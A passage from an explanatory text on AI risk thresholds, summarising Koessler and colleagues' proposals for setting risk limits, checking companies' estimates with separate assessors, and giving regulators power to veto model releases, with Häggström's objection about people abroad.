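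Setting the risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step toward a catastrophe so that no assessor can steer the overall estimate. Each assessor would need to know what to assume about the earlier steps, or they could wrongly treat related steps as independent.

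Setting a risk threshold still requires comparing harms with benefits. Whoever sets it has to decide how much danger the benefits justify, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and whether to err on the side of caution. Maritime regulators borrowed their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific discoveries.

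They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and suggest that a company whose model exceeds one might be required to notify its regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. That would answer part of Häggström's objection, at least for people whose governments had such a veto, but people in other countries would still face the risk without a say in the decision.
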